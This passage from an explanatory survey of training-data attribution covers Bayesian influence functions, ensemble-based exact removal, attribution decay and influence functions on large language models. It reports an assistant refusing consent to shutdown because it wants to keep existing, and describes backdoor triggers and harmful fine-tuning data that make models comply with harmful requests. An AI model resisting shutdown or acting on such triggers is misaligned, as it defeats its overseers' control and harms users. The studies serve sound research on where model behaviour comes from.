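| 100 | 0.45 / 0.37 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.995 / 0.996 |

The ResNet-9 results are averages over ten seeds, and the exact method does somewhat worse here than in Ilyas and Engstrom's test. For the language model, Chen and colleagues attributed only the fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, which started from a fixed checkpoint.

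Better combinations wouldn't help much, since even a benchmark that chose its 50 directions with knowledge of all the exact scores reached an LDS of only 0.39 on CIFAR-10. The scores for different queries have too little in common to compress into 50 directions. A second method, MAGE, came much closer to the exact scores in total squared error but had a lower LDS than SPELL. Queries with large scores dominate the squared error, while the LDS counts every query equally.

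### The Bayesian influence function

Both SOURCE and MAGIC need information from the training run. The Bayesian influence function needs only the trained model and the data. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, consider a probability distribution over parameters near the trained values $\hat\theta$:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^nL(z_j,\theta)-\frac{n\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\Big).$$

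Parameters with a low training loss are more probable, and the last term keeps them close to $\hat\theta$. Under this distribution, the predicted effect of removing $z_i$ on the query's average loss is the covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\,L(z_q,\theta)\big).$$

To see why, we can give $z_i$ a weight $w$ in the sum. Raising $w$ makes parameters that fit $z_i$ badly less probable. If those parameters also tend to fit the query badly, the query's average loss falls. The derivative of that average with respect to $w$ is exactly minus the covariance. Removing the example lowers $w$ from 1 to 0, so the sign becomes positive. Kreer and colleagues define their score with the opposite sign, as the effect of adding weight.

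For a quadratic loss with one parameter, $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and variance $1/(n(H+\lambda))$. If the parameter moves by a small amount $u$, the two losses change by about $g_iu$ and $g_qu$. Their covariance is $g_ig_q$ times the variance of $u$, or

$$\frac1n\cdot\frac{g_q\,g_i}{H+\lambda},$$

which is the damped influence estimate. The distribution spreads out more where the curvature is low, so sampling from it has the same effect as dividing by the curvature.

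For the five numbers, with no damping, the distribution has mean 4 and variance 1/5. The loss on the 10 is $18-6u+\tfrac12u^2$, and the loss on a query of 3 is $\tfrac12+u+\tfrac12u^2$. The linear terms have a covariance of $-6/5=-1.2$, which equals the influence estimate. The squared terms add 0.02, so the Bayesian estimate is −1.18. Both estimates are far from the actual change of −0.375 because they extrapolate from a small change in weight and there are so few data points.

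Kreer and colleagues derive the same relation for many parameters by approximating $p$ with a normal distribution. They acknowledge that this approximation isn't valid for neural networks. The covariance still exists for these networks, and it includes effects of the loss's shape that the Hessian doesn't capture.

The covariances can be estimated with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards $\hat\theta$. The method computes the losses on all the training examples and queries of interest at each draw, then calculates their covariances across the draws. It works with any differentiable network, while EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. It can also compute the influence of every training token on every query token at once.

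In retraining tests with ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian influence function had about the same LDS as EK-FAC. It did slightly worse on larger training sets, though within the margin of error, and slightly better on smaller ones. Both beat TRAK and plain gradient products, but TRAK used a single checkpoint and might have improved with averaging over several. The LDS varied a lot between repetitions of the experiment. The scored model also trained for eight epochs and the retrained ones for only one, so the test compares models at different stages of training. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, EK-FAC did better, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

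EK-FAC was also about five times faster for ResNet-9, which has only about 2 million parameters. For the largest language models in the Pythia series, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster. That comparison used 2,000 draws, 400 training sequences and 18 queries, or about 840,000 evaluations of the loss. Scoring a million training sequences with the same number of draws would take two billion evaluations. EK-FAC's disadvantage shrinks as the number of queries grows, because all queries share one decomposition. Neither method's accuracy on the largest models was checked by retraining.

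Kreer and colleagues say the main limit is the quality of the sampling. The sampler may not converge to the intended distribution, and nobody yet knows how best to set its step size or the strength of the pull towards $\hat\theta$. They also tune a factor that multiplies the training loss in $p$. For a quadratic loss without damping, doubling this factor halves the variance and therefore roughly halves every predicted effect, so the scores don't have a reliable scale. In the slides for their conference talk, they list about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens as the current limits.

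### Exact removal with ensembles

All these methods predict the effect of removing a training example. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) instead build a model from which they can remove any example without retraining. They train an ensemble of diffusion models on overlapping parts of the data. These models generate images by gradually removing noise, and the ensemble averages their predictions of the noise at every step. To remove an image, they switch off every model that trained on it.

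This works if every image trains the same number of components and no two images train the same set. For example, four components with two per image are enough for six images. Removing an image that trained components 1 and 2 leaves components 3 and 4, and every other image trained at least one of these. The number of components needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of images, so 22 components with 11 per image are enough for 705,432 images.

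The data owner has to choose this design before training, so it can't be used to explain an existing model. The ensembles tended to produce worse images than a single model when the dataset was small, but often better ones when it was large. Removal is exact in that none of the image's influence remains. But switching off half the components also discards some of what they learned from other images, so the result differs from an ensemble whose components were all retrained without the image.

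Dai and Gifford compared switching off ensemble components with retraining on sets of 384 small images. For 1,024 generated images, they checked whether any of the eight training images with the largest effect were also among the eight most similar to the generated image. This happened 272 times with the ensemble and 283 times with retrained models, while chance would give about 159. These counts are close, but they don't show whether the two methods select the same images. A linear approximation to switching off components gave 838 matches. The approximate scores looked far more plausible than the exact ones, so a resemblance between a query and its top-ranked examples is weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

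### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, used the ensembles to measure how the effect of removing one unit of training data depends on the size of the dataset. A unit was one image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. For each generated image, they removed each unit in turn and generated the image again from the same random noise. They call the largest resulting change the counterfactual radius.

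Across 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius fell as the dataset grew, roughly as a power of its size. They call this attribution decay. The power law fit pixel differences ($R^2=0.85$) better than content differences ($R^2=0.59$). The decline is more striking because a larger dataset has more units to remove, and so more chances of a large change. In a test on black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever training image was removed.

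The decay also appeared without ensembles. Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, enough for every leave-one-out refit on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, and the radius was smaller for the larger set.

Some decay is expected because the infinitesimal jackknife's predicted change contains a factor of $1/n$. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the radius still fell in another test where Dai and Gifford divided the digits into 96 units, so that each removal took out about the same share of the data at every dataset size. One possible reason is that a larger dataset contains more images that can substitute for the missing ones.

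If the same holds in other models, many leave-one-out effects in large datasets are close to zero, and a ranking of influence scores may order examples that hardly matter individually. Measuring such small effects by retraining would take many more runs, because the training noise doesn't necessarily shrink with the effects. However, the evidence comes only from image generators, and the direct check by retraining used at most 1,024 digits. Individual outputs could also still depend heavily on one example, such as a fact that appears in only one document, even though the average radius declines.

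Even when removing any single example has little effect, the data as a whole, or just a small group of examples, can still be important, as in the earlier regression with two identical points.

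## Influence functions on large language models

Pretraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers can't check its influence scores by retraining it without selected examples. Until 2023, the largest model in published work on influence functions had 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic computed scores for four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

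Each query was a prompt with a completion, and the measured output was the completion's log-probability under the model. The training examples were sequences of 512 tokens. A positive score means that adding a copy of the sequence to the training data should make the completion more likely. Many of the completions came from a conversational assistant built on a larger, fine-tuned model. The four models had only gone through pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. The scores therefore concern how pretraining made a response possible, not why the assistant gave that response rather than another.

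### Fitting EK-FAC to a transformer

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP weights, treating all other parameters as fixed. The MLP layers contain most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. However, the scores omit any effect a training sequence has on the attention weights.

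An MLP layer applies the same weights to every token, so its gradient on a 512-token sequence is a sum of 512 products $a\otimes\delta$, not the single product that K-FAC assumes. Along a given direction, the average square of this sum is 512 times that of one token if the tokens' gradients are independent with mean zero, but $512^2$ times if they are identical. Treating the tokens as independent can underestimate the curvature by a factor of up to 512, and the factor varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues accepted this error when estimating the eigenvectors, but computed EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues from gradients summed over tokens. They set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue.

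In an MLP layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, a common shape in transformers, EK-FAC stores 5.25 numbers per weight. For the largest model, the researchers split each of the two K-FAC factors into two diagonal blocks, which reduces storage to about 3.1 numbers per weight. On the 810-million-parameter model, the split changed the scores only slightly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still uses EK-FAC on MLP layers, as a compromise between accuracy and computation.

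### Searching the pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the cost of computing a gradient for every pretraining sequence.

TF-IDF filtering, a standard search technique, ranks sequences by the tokens they share with the query and gives more weight to rare tokens. Influence scores were computed only for the 10,000 highest-ranked sequences for each query. This filtering removes sequences that are related to the query in meaning but share few words with it. It can also make two queries appear to depend on different data when only their wording differs.

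Query batching, which needs no filter, uses each training gradient for many queries, provided their inverse Hessian-vector products all fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues stored each layer's part of these products as a matrix of rank 32. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this takes 1/64 of the memory of the full matrix, and it hardly changed the scores on the 52-billion-parameter model. They could then process hundreds of queries in one pass through the data. A new query requires another pass, which the compressed gradient stores described earlier avoid.

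With batching, they searched at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. They estimated that for most queries, 5 million random sequences would include at least ten with scores as high as the ten best from the TF-IDF filter. The sequences they searched were only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed some with even higher scores.

### How Grosse and colleagues checked the scores

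To check the solver, Grosse and colleagues compared influence scores with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the local change that damped scores approximate. They did this for small networks and for the 810-million-parameter language model, where they approximated the PBRF with many further training steps. EK-FAC scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA scores did, and better than plain gradient products. EK-FAC also took much less time than LiSSA when there were several queries. They didn't run this check on the three larger models, and none of the paper's claims about language models is based on retraining.

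A simpler check used completions that continued well-known passages, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The top-ranked sequences contained those passages, so the method can find clear cases of memorisation. Grosse and colleagues found no such copying in the assistant's ordinary responses. In eight queries they examined closely on the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored above 1, where a score of 1 would correspond to multiplying the completion's probability by about 2.7. They concluded that the model had learned these completions from many sequences together.

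### Abstraction and scale

The clearest pattern was that larger models' top-ranked sequences were more abstractly related to the query. In one query, an assistant asked to consent to being shut down refuses, saying it would like to continue existing. The smallest model's top sequences shared phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", but were about unrelated subjects, such as coalition politics. The largest model's top sequences included a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer is about to lose its crew, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. For a word problem about selling hair clips, one of the smallest model's top sequences was a legal text about clips on an elevator cable, while the largest model's worked through mathematical problems.

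Grosse and colleagues chose some of these examples from further down the rankings. They also skipped sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They couldn't tell whether such sequences reflected errors in the method or real influence, so the published examples may make the rankings look more sensible than they are.

A cross-language test depends less on the choice of examples. The researchers took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two English queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same sequences for their influence on the translations. That influence was almost zero in the smallest model but grew with model size.

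The scores also depended on word order. For the invented fact "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", a candidate training sentence had a high score if the description came before the name. With the name first, the score was much lower, and removing the description made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The researchers scored these sentences without training on them, so a model might still be able to learn a fact from the reversed sentence. Longer training might change the network in ways that a local approximation doesn't capture.

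On average, influence was divided about evenly among the lower, middle and upper layers, but the distribution varied with the type of text. For quotations and simple facts, influence was greater in the upper layers, while for mathematics, programming and translation it was greater in the middle layers. Restricting the calculation to the middle layers usually gave the most abstractly related sequences. These differences are a reason not to save computation by using only the last layer.

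### Influential passages and passages that state the fact

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages containing 160 billion tokens, and scored every passage for 5,415 factual queries. The compressed gradients took up 87 TB.

Their method, TrackStar, turns each gradient into the vector

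$$\psi_i=\frac{R^{-1/2}P\,V^{-1/2}g_i}{\|R^{-1/2}P\,V^{-1/2}g_i\|}$$

and scores a passage by the dot product $\psi_q^\top\psi_i$. The diagonal matrix $V$ contains each parameter's average squared gradient, which the optimiser has already estimated during training, and $P$ is a random projection to 65,536 coordinates. The matrix $R$ estimates the curvature after projection from a mixture of training and query gradients. For C4, the query gradients have 99% of the weight, which reduces the effect of wording that many queries share, such as "is located in the following country".

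Dividing by the length keeps long passages with large gradients from dominating the rankings, but the score then no longer predicts the size of an effect. Without this division and $R$, a supporting passage ranked in the top ten for only 1.5% of the facts.

Chang and colleagues measured whether the top ten passages included one that states the fact, as judged by a language model, and how much the probability of the correct answer rose after one extra training step on a top-ranked passage. For comparison, they used BM25, which ranks passages by shared words, and Gecko, a model that compares the meaning of texts.

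| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar without $R$ | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but one training step on TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect. BM25 sometimes chose the wrong passages, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%.

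Many of the influential passages contained only part of the fact. For a query about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed Addis Ababa because it associated the name with Ethiopia. About 62% of the top-ranked passages contained at least part of the answer, which could make the model more likely to produce it regardless of the question. Other passages were noise, such as a podcast about comics that ranked first for a query about the city where Cadillac began.

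TrackStar found more supporting passages as the models grew and trained for longer. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on passages that state the fact. Very common facts were an exception, possibly because a model learns them early and their gradients are small by the end of training.

### Poor results on fine-tuned models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions mostly did not work in their experiments. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Mistral, using low-rank adapters, then tested whether the training example with the highest influence on a query belonged to the same category as the query. The three tasks were to find harmful examples among harmless ones, examples of the same class, and examples with the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that makes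 the model comply with harmful requests.

They compared plain gradient products, LiSSA and DataInf with representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and uses no gradients. The table gives the accuracy for Llama-2.

| Task | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
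| Harmful examples, 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten sentence transformations | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Ten types of arithmetic problem | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| One backdoor trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Five backdoor triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

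After fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, Llama-2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a mixture that included a few harmful examples raised this to 90.48%, so those examples clearly mattered as a group. Yet when harmful examples made up 8% of the data, the influence methods almost never ranked one of them first. At the same proportion on Mistral, representation similarity ranked a harmful example first 96% of the time, but only 16% of the harmful examples were near the top of its ranking.

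In the other tasks, as in the DataInf test on word problems, a matching category is only a proxy for influence. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. Examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models for emotions and sentence transformations, while all the methods did about equally well for arithmetic. Fine-tuning on the selected examples tests how useful they are on their own, which can differ from the effect of removing them from the full data.

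The first of Li and colleagues' three explanations is that the inverse Hessian is too inaccurate to help. They argue that a low-rank Hessian with damping has an inverse close to $I/\lambda$, so the scores are nearly plain gradient products. But the inverse can still be far from $I/\lambda$ in the few directions where the Hessian has curvature. In Klochkov and Liu's full Llama-1 model, the correct multiplier in the direction of highest curvature is 1/1,605, while $I/\lambda$ gives 1/5. Gradients also tend to be large in such directions. LiSSA's scores may instead resemble gradient products because the solver was stopped too early, and DataInf can correct only a few directions.

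Their second explanation is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence. The influence methods' accuracy varied a lot between checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed accurate. Grosse and colleagues had also expected fine-tuning to be difficult for influence functions, because a model with far more parameters than examples can fit the data in many ways, and the optimiser determines which fit it reaches.

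Li and colleagues argue that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. However, an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, because it multiplies the change by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length can have opposite effects on a query.

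Later solvers weaken the first explanation but don't fully answer the criticism. Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC or ASTRA, which have predicted retraining better than simpler methods in smaller models. *Under the Influence* cites one study of fine-tuned models in which EK-FAC-type methods agreed more closely with leave-one-out retraining than TrackStar did, and another in which EK-FAC and plain gradient products often performed equally well. MAGIC predicted the effects of fine-tuning data on Gemma-2B almost perfectly, which shows that these effects can be predictable, at least for a fixed initialisation and data order. But MAGIC doesn't assume that training has converged, so its success suggests that this assumption is part of the problem.

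The choice of query output also affects which training data scores as influential. *Concept Influence* (2026) examined a model fine-tuned on data that gave it an "evil" character. Standard influence scores mostly reflected generic subjects in the query, such as legal terms and tax relief. Scores for influence on an internal representation of the trait, instead of on the loss, identified data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The loss on a harmful response depends partly on the response's grammar, layout and topic, which harmless examples can teach.

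### Tests with filtered training data

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether top-ranked examples have the property that a query depends on. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that contained a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these queries, the removed sentences made the difference, though only one training run supports each comparison.

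To isolate the property, the researchers took a training sentence's influence on a correct query, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtracted its influence on an incorrect version, "The boy hurt herself". In most combinations of property, model size and method, this difference was larger on average for training sentences with the property than for others.

The top ten sentences were less reliable. With the best method for each property, the share with that property was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 51% for two other constructions, 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and 35% for facts. Precision on reflexives was much higher in models trained on less data, while precision on the other constructions changed little with the amount of training. K-FAC did best on all four constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient products were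 the weakest overall. BM25 found reflexives perfectly because the two versions of the query differ in exactly the word it has to match.

Most of the remaining grammatical results were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it can teach the model that a pronoun should match "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, K-FAC's top ten contained both parts of the fact in 19% of cases and only one part in 66%, much as Chang and colleagues had found for the larger model. The filtering test is less informative for facts, because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

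In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained models to test whether such indirectly relevant sentences matter. They first trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, and retrained each model with the same initial weights and data order.

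For all 15 phenomena and all five models, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points, and the range was 3.2 to 44.4. Removing the sentences with the greatest word overlap, as measured by BM25, lowered accuracy less. The effects were also specific, since removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

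Given these results, low precision in Sindlinger and colleagues' figures doesn't always mean the ranking is wrong, because a top-ranked sentence without the expected property may still be important for learning it. But Dai and colleagues removed about 2.5% of the data at once, and a large group can have a clear effect even if the ranking within it is poor. Their models were also almost 800 times smaller than the largest Grosse and colleagues studied.

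### Comparing the substitutes for retraining

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the PBRF | The solver computes the intended local change | Whether that change resembles retraining |
| One extra training step | The example can still move the output | What the model would be like without it |
| A known property | The ranking finds related data | Whether those examples caused the behaviour |
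| Unlearning a group | The finished model depends on that group | Whether a model trained without it would behave the same way |
| Retraining a small model | Removing the data changes what the model learns | Whether a larger model depends on the same data |

Bae and colleagues' test on handwritten digits showed that influence scores can agree almost perfectly with the PBRF even when they don't agree at all with retraining from scratch.

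An extra training step can even give the wrong sign for the effect of removal. In the earlier two-parameter example, a small step on the training example would lower the query's loss, but so would removing it. The test therefore favours methods that resemble a single optimiser step, although TrackStar's large advantage over unnormalised gradient products shows that this resemblance doesn't guarantee a good score.

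Testing groups of documents instead of single ones makes the effects easier to measure. Matlin and colleagues (2026) found that scores for individual documents were too noisy, so they grouped documents by topic and format. They checked the group scores by unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a finished model. Unlearning avoids another pretraining run, but the result also depends on how well the unlearning works. It may leave some of the group's influence in place or damage abilities that came from other data.

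Using several kinds of test also makes it harder to pick a convenient answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose an attribution method because it supports the claim they want to make, even after other methods gave negative results.

Retraining a small model comes closest to answering the original leave-one-out question, but the results may not hold for a larger model. If Grosse and colleagues are right that larger models generalise more abstractly, a small model and a large one may depend on different training examples even when they give the same answer.
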